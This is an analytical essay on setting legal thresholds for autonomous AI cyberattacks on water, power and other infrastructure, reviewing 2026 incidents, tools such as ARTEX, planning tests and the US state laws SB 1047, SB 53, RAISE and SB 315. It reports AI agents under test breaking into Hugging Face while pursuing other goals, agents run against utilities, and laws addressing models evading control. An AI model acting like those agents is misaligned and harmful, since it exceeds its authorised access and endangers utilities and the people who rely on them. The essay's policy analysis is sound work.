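# Autonomous AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure: setting a legal threshold for human oversight, physical harm and service disruption

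## Control systems, AI agents and the parts of a legal standard

An autonomous cyberattack is an unauthorised intrusion into computer systems, or a disruption of them, in which an AI agent chooses and carries out the steps. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to take a series of actions towards a goal. Critical infrastructure includes power grids, waterworks, ports and hospitals. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI risks to critical infrastructure, defines it as systems whose disruption would significantly affect public safety, economic stability, national security or essential services.

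Breaking into these systems is already a crime in most countries. The newer question is whether an attack that no human meaningfully supervised or could have stopped should be a separate legal wrong. If so, it could become one when the agent gets in, when it creates a serious danger, or only when people lose water or power or are killed. Choosing between these options requires some knowledge of the engineering.

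### A pumping station and its computers

A water utility might have a booster station, a small building whose pump pushes drinking water up to a few thousand homes on a hill, and an office with computers for email, billing and customer records. If criminals lock the billing computers, bills go out late and private data may leak, but the pump keeps running. The homes can lose water if the criminals reach the computer that controls the pump, even if billing is unaffected.

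The computer that runs the pump is operational technology, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. Inside the station, a sensor measures the pressure in the pipe and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target, called the set point, and sends the motor a command to speed up, slow down or stop. The loop then repeats. A worker in a control room watches the readings on a screen and can change the set point from there.

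The controller is usually a programmable logic controller, a small, rugged industrial computer. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia water systems were hacked. Were minicomputers the way in?* (2026), the Georgia Tech researcher Saman Zonouz likened it to the simple controller in a home thermostat. In a treatment plant, one controller may only open a valve when the water reaches a certain level, or dose the chlorine. Many utilities have small staffs, so they put these devices on remote links that let one employee watch a distant pump or receive an alarm at night. Outsiders can use the same links to reach the controllers, as Homeland Security News Wire's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems* (2026) explains.

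Habits that protect an office work badly at the station. An office worker can reboot a frozen laptop; an operator often cannot reboot a controller without interrupting the water, and by NIST's account must plan outages days or weeks ahead. Office equipment lasts three to five years, control equipment ten to fifteen or longer, and many older devices lack encryption or password protection. In an office the secrecy and accuracy of data come first, at the station human safety does. This matters for a legal threshold, because a law on data breaches can count stolen records, whereas an attack on the station may steal nothing at all. Its harm appears as lost pressure and hours without water. (Hospitals are an awkward case. The loss of ordinary records and scheduling computers can delay treatment, so a standard confined to operational technology would miss much of the harm there.)

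A safety system is separate equipment that brings a process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a dangerous limit. The best-known type is typically found in chemical works, refineries and nuclear plants. Engineers traditionally kept it physically apart from the ordinary controls so that a failure of the controls would not disable it, although some modern designs let the two communicate. A water booster station would more likely have something simpler, such as a switch that cuts the motor when pressure climbs too high. An intruder who takes over the station's controller can stop the water, and one who also defeats the switch may be able to burst a pipe. NIST similarly distinguishes interference with equipment protection, which endangers costly machinery, from interference with safety systems, which endangers life.

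Attackers have already targeted protective functions. Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026) cites an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on intrusions in which attackers disabled critical shutdown and alarm logic, creating unsafe conditions without alerting operators.

### Why manual operation limits the damage

In November 2023 hackers got into a real booster station, which regulates water pressure for two townships near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. According to WaterWorld's *Aliquippa, Pennsylvania suffers cyberattack on booster station PLC*, they reached nothing else in the system. The station sent an alarm, staff switched to manual control, and the chairman of the water authority said nobody had ever been at risk.

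On 26 and 27 July 2026, a similar but larger attack targeted more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota. Plymouth, South St. Paul and Maple Plain reported disruption to automated controls or communications and continued operating manually, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*. In Braham, however, the well and treatment plant shut down until operators restored service. A ransomware attack in Minot, North Dakota, in March 2026 forced operators to read gauges by hand for 16 hours, but The National Law Review's *Water Treatment Facility Downed with Ransomware Attack* (2026) reports no effect on the supply or quality of water for about 80,000 users.

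A pump needs electricity and a closed switch, but it can run without the computer if somebody learns of the trouble, can get to the building, finds a manual control there and knows how to use it. NIST recommends that designers plan for a system to move from full automation to an emergency mode, in which operators do more, and then to manual operation with no automation.

Each part of that proviso can fail. The Christian Science Monitor's *Is our water safe?* points out that not every water authority has a built-in manual backup. Operators may not learn of the trouble if attackers manipulate the data on their displays. CISA has warned of Iranian-affiliated attackers who did this. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight partner agencies for utilities adopting AI themselves, warns that workers who rely too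 much on AI can lose the ability to run equipment safely by hand.

Harm can also occur before the worker arrives. The FBI (2026) and the Environmental Protection Agency announced that utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since 27 July, some of which degraded water operations. The effects included flooding and loss of pressure. Loss of pressure could let untreated groundwater seep into pipes, according to Mondaq. US officials cited in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026) said that some utilities issued boil-water notices. A household under such a notice still has running water, so it is hard to say whether the service has failed.

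None of these accounts describes an AI agent at work, but they show the scale of real attacks. A legal threshold set at the severity of a poisoned reservoir would exclude nearly everything attackers did to American water systems in 2026.

### AI that advises and AI that acts

An AI agent is built on the same kind of model that answers questions in a chat window. A program around the model gives it a goal and a set of tools. When the model's text contains a command, the program runs it and feeds the result back to the model, which then produces the next step. This repeats until the agent reaches the goal or uses up its budget of time or money, or until a person stops it.

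Suppose a man wants to cut off the water to homes on a hill. He can ask a chatbot to explain an error message from the water system's controller, then type the commands himself. Every step then passes through a person who knows its purpose and can change his mind. He can instead give an agent the goal and leave it running overnight. When one approach fails, the agent tries another, perhaps hundreds of times, and he learns the outcome in the morning. Many cases would fall in between, with a person approving some steps but not others.

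CISA and its partners make the same distinction for AI that utilities install themselves. A system that only recommends maintenance can feed into the ordinary process for approving changes. They urge caution with a system that acts on the controls directly, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. An attacker's agent poses the same problem, and the utility has had no chance to put limits on it. Thapa and colleagues list human-paced decision-making among the long-standing assumptions behind infrastructure security. A worker who needs forty minutes to reach the booster station might arrive in time to stop an intruder who takes two days to get from the first login to the pump, but not one who takes two minutes.

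An agent can also break into the station when nobody intended it as a target. In July 2026 agents in a test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial cyber security at Siemens Energy, wrote in the trade magazine POWER that recent break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were side effects of attempts to reach another goal, and that infrastructure operators should view them as near misses. An agent that breaks into someone else's pump while pursuing another goal fits neither of the two categories of risk in *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024), the report of a workshop at Georgetown University: malicious use of AI against infrastructure, and failures of AI deployed within it.

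Crichton and colleagues also observed that adding AI does not necessarily create a new threat, since capable and motivated attackers already target these systems. This is a serious argument against any special rule, because the homes on the hill lose water whether a person or an AI agent stops the pump. But hacking offences generally require a person who meant to break in, and there may be no such person behind an unsupervised agent.

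### The elements, and one case taken apart

Lawyers divide a legal standard into elements, separate facts that a prosecutor or regulator must establish one by one. If one is missing the standard does not apply, however bad the rest looks. For autonomous attacks on infrastructure the elements are these:

- Target: the systems that the standard protects.
- Act: what the agent has to do to them, from bare access to changing a control setting.
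- Human-oversight condition: the part that confines the standard to conduct which no human meaningfully supervised or could stop.
- Risk or result: whether danger is enough, or harm must have occurred.
- Kind and size of harm: injury, damage, pollution or loss of service, and how much of it.
- Fault: what the responsible person or company intended, knew or carelessly ignored.
- Causation: the link between the agent's act and the harm.

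A hypothetical rule shows how the parts of a legal standard interact. Under this rule, a person commits an offence if they recklessly let an AI agent interfere with a public utility's controls without meaningful human supervision, and the interference cuts off service to more than 1,000 homes for more than six hours. Recklessness means knowingly disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

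In this case, also invented, a security contractor sets an agent to test a client's office network overnight. The contractor knows that the agent accessed other companies' machines in two earlier runs. At 2 a.m. the agent reaches the booster station and stops the pump. No alarm sounds, and 3,000 homes have no water for nine hours. Every element is present, so the contractor is guilty. Each row below changes one fact and keeps the others the same as far as possible.

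| Element | Changed fact | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The pump waters a private golf course | No offence under this rule; ordinary computer-crime law may apply |
| Act | The agent reads the pressure figures and leaves | No offence: access without interference |
| Human oversight | The contractor watches and approves every command | No offence under this rule; probably an ordinary hacking offence |
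| Risk or result | An alarm sounds and a worker restarts the pump by hand before any tap runs dry | No offence, though a rule against creating a substantial risk might apply |
| Size of harm | Water returns after four hours | No offence: below the limit |
| Fault | The agent had never strayed, and the contractor had blocked outside connections | No offence: no recklessness |
| Causation | The motor had burnt out an hour earlier | No offence: the agent's command changed nothing |

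The row on human oversight looks perverse because the special offence excludes a contractor who approves every command but covers one who slept while the agent acted, even though the first is more to blame. This does little harm if the ordinary hacking offence carries at least as heavy a penalty, but otherwise the worse conduct receives the lighter punishment.

In the row on risk or result, the outcome under a rule based on results depends on luck. The contractor did exactly what he did before, but a worker's quick drive saved him. A rule based on risk removes that luck, but it is hard to say whether the manual backup should count when estimating the danger. If it counts, the intrusion at Aliquippa carried little risk, but if it doesn't, almost any tampering with a controller looks dangerous.

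### Four uses of a threshold

The contractor faced a criminal charge. Legislators and governments could use much the same definition for other purposes, and a threshold that suits one purpose may be wrong for another.

Criminal law punishes a person after the event, possibly with prison. That is a reason to set a precise limit and to require proof of fault and a fairly serious harm or danger.

A safety duty on AI developers applies before any attack happens. The company must test its models and guard against their taking part in an attack on critical infrastructure, so nobody has to identify a particular target or prove causation. The legal definition of an attack describes a scenario to prevent. Lawmakers may limit that definition to disasters, as California did with "catastrophic risk" in its 2025 law SB 53, but developers would then not have to plan for smaller disruptions, such as a nine-hour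 local water outage.

The threshold for a duty to report incidents can be much lower, since reporting takes little effort and near misses are worth knowing about. It would be sensible to require a report of an incident like Aliquippa, even though it would be a poor case to prosecute as a catastrophe. American utilities already have reporting obligations under the Safe Drinking Water Act, and Mondaq expected final rules under a wider statute, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, in September 2026. A human-oversight condition would be hard for utilities to apply. After an outage in Clayton County, Georgia, which officials were investigating as a possible cyberattack, a spokeswoman for the water authority told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that she could not confirm whether programmable logic controllers had played any part. A utility in that position can hardly say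 whether an AI agent was responsible, let alone whether anyone was supervising it. The utility's duty to report should probably depend on the effects alone. Questions about the agent are better put to the company that ran it, which may have its logs.

No ordinary prosecutor enforces a prohibition between states, and a false accusation can start a conflict, so proof of who was responsible matters more than the exact number of homes affected. That proof is often missing. Mondaq reports that two groups with links to Iran claimed the Minnesota attack, but the announcement by the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency named no country or group. The human-oversight condition also has a different effect between states than in a criminal court, because a government could interpret a ban on unsupervised attacks as permission to carry out the same attack under an officer's supervision.

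## What AI agents have done, and can do, against infrastructure

Reports of AI attacks on utilities cover different kinds of events. Some attackers ran AI-written scripts themselves, others left the steps to an agent, and agents being tested at AI companies broke into organisations that nobody had told them to attack. If a legal threshold includes a human-oversight condition, it matters who directed each attack as well as how the attack affected the service. Laboratory tests provide separate evidence of what a model might be able to do, usually without a real victim.

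### Scripts for Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Department of Energy (DOE) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) joined CISA and the FBI in publishing *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. They warned American operators that hackers were studying these common programmable logic controllers at US sites and using AI to write scripts for attacking them. The most targeted sectors were manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings. The targeted models included safety controllers, which handle protective functions.

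People directed this campaign and used AI as a programmer might, to write and revise code faster. The agencies considered this a real advance for the attackers because it greatly reduces the skill and time needed to attack industrial equipment, but they did not describe an agent carrying out an attack by itself.

They also did not report any outage or damage. They assessed that the hackers were probably gathering information and preparing for later disruption. But the hackers wrote data to controllers as well as reading it. If hackers did this at the booster station and the pump kept running, they would have altered the memory of the computer that controls a neighbourhood's water without any household noticing. The sample offence in the previous section would not apply, since it requires a loss of service. A rule based on risk might apply, but a prosecutor would have to show what the alteration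 could have caused.

In *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026), the Axios reporter Sam Sabin noted that the same type of controller played a key part in that summer's attacks on US water systems. This does not establish that AI-written scripts caused any of the outages. Sabin also cited a report in The Telegraph that Iran-backed hackers had broken into a British power plant, prompting a four-day shutdown that did not affect the country's wider power supply. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, an industrial security company, had medium confidence that one group was behind both the American and the British attacks. The type of British plant and the devices involved were still unknown, and nothing in the account shows that an AI agent was involved in the attack on it.

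Experts told Sabin that AI was not fundamentally changing how hackers get into these systems. Mueller said that attackers might once have had to obtain a controller or study its manuals before they could target it. A model shortens that preparation, and a person can still carry out the rest of the attack.

### ARTEX and the typed objective

ARTEX is an open-source program for penetration testing, in which specialists attack a client's network with permission to find its weaknesses. According to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026), ARTEX turns a plain-language objective into commands, which AI agents run with minimal human input. A developer using the name "Autumn-27" released it in July 2026. On 13 November the FBI warned that hackers had used it since at least August against organisations in many sectors, including energy and healthcare.

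Some of the intrusions took less than three hours from the first targeting to privileged access, meaning control of an account with powers that ordinary users lack. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that one campaign stole personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The speed is alarming for anyone defending a network at night. It is weaker evidence of the danger to a waterworks, because an intruder with an administrator's account on the office network may still have much to do before they can control the pumps.

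Accounts of another case disagree on whether hackers gained access or only attempted it, a difference that would matter to a court. The hackers compromised ConnectWise Cloud Backup and then targeted its customers. Infosecurity Magazine writes that this gave them access to more than 2,250 customers. The FBI's statement, quoted in Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026), refers to attempts to sign in. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks* (2026) likewise cautions that these were not 2,250 confirmed breaches, and adds that the FBI named no hospital or government department as having been breached with ARTEX. The FBI alert confirms that hackers aimed the tool at healthcare organisations, but it gives no example of a patient who lost care.

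An agent's own record of its work may be wrong. Amazon's decoy systems captured agent activity between 3 October and 5 November, and Amazon judged with moderate confidence that ARTEX was involved. The agents were searching for credentials to commercial AI models, and the hackers used stolen keys to pay for further searches. But IBTimes UK reports that Amazon could not verify what the agents claimed to have achieved on systems it did not monitor. If an agent's log showed that it had stopped a pump, a prosecutor would still want the utility's pressure records to confirm it.

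ARTEX also shows why a legal test based on whether "a human" could have stopped an attack needs to specify which human. Its developer removed the original from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, after reports of abuse, and said it was only for authorised testing. Copies and a commercial version stayed in circulation, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles exposed to the internet, though nobody knows how many belonged to criminals. The developer can no longer stop attacks that use ARTEX, but the person who typed the objective probably can, at least while he is awake and has access to the console.

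ARTEX relies on outside AI models. It can use American models, but the attackers' consoles that investigators analysed mostly ran Chinese ones, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. The FBI attributed this to the models' capability, low cost and lack of visible safeguards when a user presents a request as penetration testing. A safety duty that binds only American developers would probably miss much of this use.

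### Five attacks in Switzerland

On 1 May 2026, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) discussed AI mainly as a tool for finding software flaws, but warned that advanced models could also help people develop malware more efficiently (*Use of AI in vulnerability management*, 2026). On 24 November, it announced on its news page, *Hot topics* (2026), the first confirmed attacks in the country carried out with the help of AI agents. The victims included operators of critical infrastructure in at least two sectors.

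Two days later the agency's director, Florian Schütz, told the public broadcaster SRF that there had been five attacks and that four had succeeded. Three of the five targeted infrastructure operators, and two of those succeeded, without major disruption, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). The agency had first said that every attack it knew of had succeeded, and it did not explain the change.

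Reports of AI-agent attacks in Switzerland do not establish that an agent broke into a waterworks. CNA's *AI agents used in five cyber attacks in Switzerland, government says* lists providers of electricity, water and telecommunications among the targets, citing SRF. But The Hacker News gives these three as examples of what Switzerland counts as critical infrastructure, and Moneycab's *Erste Cyberangriffe auf kritische Schweizer Infrastruktur mit KI-Agenten* (2026) treats electricity and drinking water the same way. The NCSC named no victim, and its notice referred to the compromise of IT systems, which might mean billing and email, without mentioning controllers.

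The human role is equally unclear. The NCSC's general description is of agents that find weaknesses and carry out attacks on their own, switching methods when a defence gets in the way. But nobody has publicly identified who launched the five attacks, so outsiders cannot tell whether a person was choosing targets, approving steps or not supervising at all. This is a serious problem for a human-oversight condition, because a prosecutor could not yet establish it in any of the five, even though they are among the best-confirmed agent attacks on infrastructure operators anywhere.

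Four successes in five reported cases don't establish a success rate, because companies notice and report a breach more readily than a failed attempt. The three attacks on infrastructure operators are also few compared with the 200 mandatory reports of attacks on critical infrastructure that the Swiss NCSC received in the first half of 2026. However, all five cases reached the agency within a few days.

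Agencies in neighbouring countries reported similar activity that week. Italy's national incident response team described agents that ran in parallel without human input and broke into a large number of systems within a few hours. Britain's cyber security centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, some of which caused downtime on internet-facing services, according to The Hacker News. That downtime is the closest these warnings come to describing a service disruption. The affected service could be anything from a company's website to a portal that patients use to book appointments, and neither outage would be physical harm.

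### Break-ins nobody ordered

Someone typed in an objective for ARTEX. By contrast, Simonovich described the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as side effects of work towards another goal. People at OpenAI had started the July test, but nobody had chosen Hugging Face as a target.

The case fits the idea of an undirected attack better than anything in the Swiss or ARTEX record, but the target falls outside the standard because an outage at Hugging Face would inconvenience programmers, not cut off a water supply. Whether the case meets the human-oversight condition may depend on whether the law requires someone to supervise the agents' choice of target or only to be able to stop them. There may have been no one supervising that choice, but the company running the test could presumably have shut it down once it learned that something had gone wrong.

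An agent might also do damage at a utility unintentionally. In *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (2026), Sabin pointed out that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands, so even a failed attack could disrupt essential operations. For example, an agent looking for a password might try every machine it can find, including the old controller at a booster station. If the controller freezes, the homes on the hill lose water, even though neither the agent nor any person had a goal involving water. Ordinary hacking law, which looks for somebody who meant to break in, would struggle with that case more than with any of the attacks above.

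### Autonomy and physical harm have not met

In no confirmed case has an AI agent acting without human direction caused injury, damage or pollution. Attacks confirmed to involve agents have had no reported physical effects. Agent involvement is unconfirmed in the attacks with the clearest physical effects on utilities.

| Case | Who directed the attack | Effect on service |
|---|---|---|
| Braham, Minnesota, July 2026 | Unknown; no sign that an AI agent took part | Well and water treatment plant shut down |
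| British power plant, summer 2026 | Iran-backed hackers, by a newspaper's account; no sign that an AI agent took part | Plant shut for four days; national supply unaffected |
| Siemens controllers, August 2026 | People, with scripts written by AI | None reported |
| ARTEX campaigns, from August 2026 | People set the objective and agents carried out the steps | Data theft; no utility outage reported |
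| Swiss infrastructure operators, November 2026 | Unknown attackers using AI agents | No major disruption |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Nobody chose the target | No utility involved |

An autonomous AI attack could have caused physical harm or disrupted service without being recognized, since a small utility whose pump stops may never find out what gave the command. But a lawmaker drafting a threshold now has no known example of such an attack, and must combine the human role in one set of cases with the harm in another.

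Some of the largest disruptions connected with AI in autumn 2026 came from repairs rather than attacks. AI models had been finding software flaws faster than organisations could fix them. A rush to install updates caused outages that blocked access to Microsoft email in 70 countries and halted all air traffic in the United States, according to US officials cited by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, relaying a Financial Times article. A rule based only on the size of a disruption and the involvement of AI might cover the people repairing the systems, but the requirement of an unauthorised act excludes them.

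### What the tests measured

Researchers at Frenos, a cybersecurity company, tested whether ten AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems such as the software that monitors water treatment. They gave each model an objective and information about a potential target, and the model had to work out the steps to reach the objective. Sabin reports that they ran nearly 17,000 tests, and in 2,520 of them the model tried to build a complete plan.

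Three of the ten models produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts. The other results are harder to interpret:

- Three models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier of capability succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts.
- The best foreign open-weight model, meaning one whose files anyone can download and run, succeeded in 36.2%.
- The best American open-weight model succeeded in 5.2%.

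So a downloadable foreign model did better than three supposedly frontier ones. Frenos did not name any of the models, so outsiders cannot check why. A low score might mean that a model lacked the knowledge or that it refused the task. These have opposite implications for policy, because a model that refused might do the task if somebody removed its safeguards, while one that lacked the knowledge still could not. Frenos also works in the industry that sells protection against such attacks, which is a reason to want an independent repeat of the test with named models, though not to dismiss the figures.

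The larger limitation is that a sound plan can still fail when an agent carries it out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan has ten steps and that each attempt at a step has an independent 80% chance of working. If the agent tries each step once, the whole plan works about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If it can try each step twice, the chance that a given step works rises to 96%, and the chance that all ten work rises to about 66%. An agent that can keep retrying could therefore make a mediocre plan dangerous, provided that the defenders do not notice the failed attempts and the equipment survives them.

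In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues had ten security professionals, six existing AI agents and their own new agent system, ARTEMIS (not to be confused with ARTEX), look for weaknesses in a live university network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS came second overall, so at most one of the professionals did better. This is stronger evidence than a written plan because the agents had to act on a real network. But the participants were looking for ways into a university's network, and none of them was trying to stop a pump or open a breaker.

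### Missing from the tests: people and pumps

ARTEX produces noisy traffic that can set off alarms, according to Infosecurity Magazine, although its speed leaves defenders little time to coordinate a response. A planning test has no defenders, so it can't show whether the alarms would give them enough time to stop a real attack.

An attack may also require knowledge of the particular process. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme, which Antena 3 attributes to the United States and Israel, took years of preparation and a physical replica of the Iranian centrifuge systems. Robert Lee, who heads the industrial security company Dragos, says that hacking groups can now use language models to read equipment manuals and study past accidents. That replaces some of the expertise. But a manual describes a type of controller, and an attacker who wants to cause serious harm may need to know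 which valve at a particular water station feeds a hospital and how long the water in the station's tank will last.

Safety equipment and manual operation can also keep a dangerous command from cutting off the water. Computer Weekly's *US tells CNI orgs to stop connecting OT kit to the web* describes guidance in which US agencies had already told operators to practise running their systems manually. The attack would count as a success in a test that stops at the controller, even if no household lost water.

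Thapa and colleagues note more generally that research on AI security often assumes offline evaluation and a controlled environment, while infrastructure operators must keep old equipment running continuously and sometimes have very little time to intervene. Tests can therefore understate the danger as well as overstate it. A failed command that scores zero in a laboratory might freeze the controller at the booster station. Harry Thomas, the co-founder of Frenos, also told Sabin that his researchers had guided the models with a relatively simple setup, and that a better one could have improved their results.

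A 90% score for planning is decent evidence that the expertise needed for an attack protects utilities less than it used to. A legal assessment should not treat the score as a 90% probability of harm, because how often an attack would cut off water depends at least as much on the utility as on the model.

### Are people with AI the more urgent danger?

Some security specialists, including Lee, think the attention to autonomous agents distracts from what criminals and governments are already doing with AI's help. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had warned in an essay that a swarm of agents might be able to take control of the whole internet within six to twelve months. According to Antena 3, Lee thinks the situation is less bad than people like to imagine but worse than most of them realise. He believes utilities can be defended but expects the defence to fail.

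The figures partly support him. Charl van der Walt, who leads security research at Orange Cyberdefense, tracks cyber extortion, in which hackers steal data to sell it or demand a ransom. His team counted about 1,500 incidents in 2020, 7,100 in 2025 and 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026. Some of the attackers in 2026 may have used AI tools, but Orange found no automated attack led by AI among the 7,500. Most of the growth also came before capable agents existed, as crime became more professional and cryptocurrency made payment easier.

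Marcus Hutchins, the British researcher who stopped the WannaCry virus in 2017, says that hackers mostly use AI for phishing, or tricking people into giving up their passwords. If that works, they have little reason to pay for anything more advanced. Nic Adams, a security executive quoted by Computer Weekly, argued that attackers choose utilities' systems because they are defenceless and breaking in takes no great sophistication.

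This seems right about most of the harm so far, but it is weaker as a forecast. Orange's count ends in September, before the Swiss cases and most of the recorded ARTEX activity. It covers extortion, whose victims may never learn which tools the thieves used. It would not include an agent that reached a controller by accident while pursuing something else. Lee's own account of operational technology also suggests that the past record may be a poor guide. He thinks these systems are often badly protected because they used to be so difficult to attack, and AI reduces that difficulty.

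Even if the sceptics are only half right, their argument is a problem for legislators. A law that covered only unsupervised agents would leave out the hackers who prepared scripts for Siemens controllers and whoever shut down the British power plant. These are the people most likely to cut off someone's water next year, and they would have to be covered by ordinary hacking law.

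## How AI safety laws and bills define an autonomous cyberattack

Lawmakers in three American states have enacted a definition that covers only cyberattacks no human meaningfully supervised. They wrote it to regulate AI developers, not hackers, and it does not mention power, water, ports or hospitals. An earlier California bill named critical infrastructure and would also have covered attacks that people directed with a model's help.

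### The bill that named critical infrastructure

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take reasonable care against an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a database copy of the bill, lists several kinds of critical harm, and an attack on a utility could fall under two of them.

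One harm defined in the California bill was mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition applied whether the model carried out the attack or provided "precise instructions" for it, however closely a human supervised it. The hackers who used AI to write scripts for Siemens controllers might have met this definition if they had gone on to cause enough damage. *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, has the same wording for the version that legislators passed.

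The other kind had the same minimum for casualties and damage but applied to any target. The model had to act with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and do something that would be a crime if a human did it with intent, recklessness or gross negligence. An April draft of California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) instead required the model to act "autonomously". The later phrase is easier to satisfy because it covers a model under light supervision, such as an agent whose log a contractor glances at once an hour.

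SB 1047 therefore treated infrastructure and human oversight as separate criteria. If an agent had blacked out a city, the attack would have qualified because of its target, regardless of whether a human was overseeing the agent. Later laws dropped the infrastructure criterion and kept a stricter version of the oversight condition.

### SB 53, clause by clause

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law's central term is "catastrophic risk", which California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines in one long sentence that is easier to follow with an example.

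Suppose an AI company leaves an agent running overnight on a test. The agent breaks into a regional grid operator's network and opens circuit breakers, cutting power to two million people for two days.

The definition begins with "a foreseeable and material risk", so the company has to consider the possibility of a blackout even if none has happened. The statute gives no figure for how likely a material risk must be.

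The risk must come from a frontier developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. An overnight test is a use, so the risk can qualify even if the company had not released the model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and a frontier developer is whoever trained it. The programmer who released ARTEX, a hacking tool that runs on other companies' models, would have no duties under SB 53 unless he had trained a model of that size.

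The model must "materially contribute" to the harm but need not be its only cause, so a grid operator's weak passwords would not excuse the company. However, the statute excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model itself did not materially contribute.

The harm must also be either death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.

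SB 53 requires all of the harm to arise from "a single incident", which it does not define. In July 2026 hackers attacked more than 30 Minnesota water systems over two days. If AI agents did the same and caused $40 million of damage at each of 30 utilities, the total would be $1.2 billion. That would exceed the bill's damage floor only if the whole campaign counted as one incident, because the damage at each utility is far below it. SB 1047 avoided this problem by including a "series of cyberattacks". SB 53's narrower wording is poorly suited to software that can run in many copies at once.

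Finally, the incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- engaging in certain conduct "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The conduct in the middle item is either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The comparison with a human crime applies only to those four offences, so a cyberattack does not have to meet it. The statute leaves open the hard question of how much supervision counts as "meaningful".

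SB 53 doesn't define "cyberattack" either, and it doesn't use the term "critical infrastructure." It has a human-oversight condition and a minimum level of harm, but it doesn't require a particular kind of target. An agent that wipes out $1 billion of a bank's data qualifies just as much as one that burns out $1 billion of transformers.

A regulator could also apply the item on evading control to the overnight test if the agent had broken out of its test environment. It would not matter whether an engineer was watching as the agent opened the breakers, because the supervision condition applies only to the middle item.

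### Developer duties and no new crime

The statute requires large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million, to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents.

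SB 53 carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. Violations include failing to publish a document, making a false statement, missing a report or not following the framework, but not causing a blackout. If the company behind the overnight test had followed its framework and reported on time, it would owe nothing under the law for the blackout that left two million people without power, though other laws would still apply.

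SB 53 has no penalty for a person who launches an attack but is not a frontier developer. A contractor who lets an agent stop the pump at a booster station, for example, would not be penalized under it, even if the harm were enormous. A legislator who copied the definition into a criminal code would have to add the elements that connect it to a defendant, including what the defendant did and knew.

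The statute does bar developers from retaliating against employees who report danger. This protects workers whose job covers critical safety incidents and who reasonably believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection could matter for infrastructure because an engineer may see an agent probing a utility's network long before anyone outside the company does.

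### Copies and departures

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use almost the same definition as SB 53. The amended New York text, *Senate Bill 8828* (New York State Senate, 2026), repeats the floor, the single-incident limit and the oversight phrase. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026), the amendment is the final version of the act and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

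Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two. The main addition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is an annual independent audit of large developers from 2028. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

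Two other Illinois bills use similar definitions for different purposes. SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, keeps SB 53's definition but would forbid a large developer to use or deploy a model that poses an unreasonable catastrophic risk, no matter how thorough the developer's paperwork is. SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would use its definition to shield developers from liability for critical harms if they meet certain conditions.

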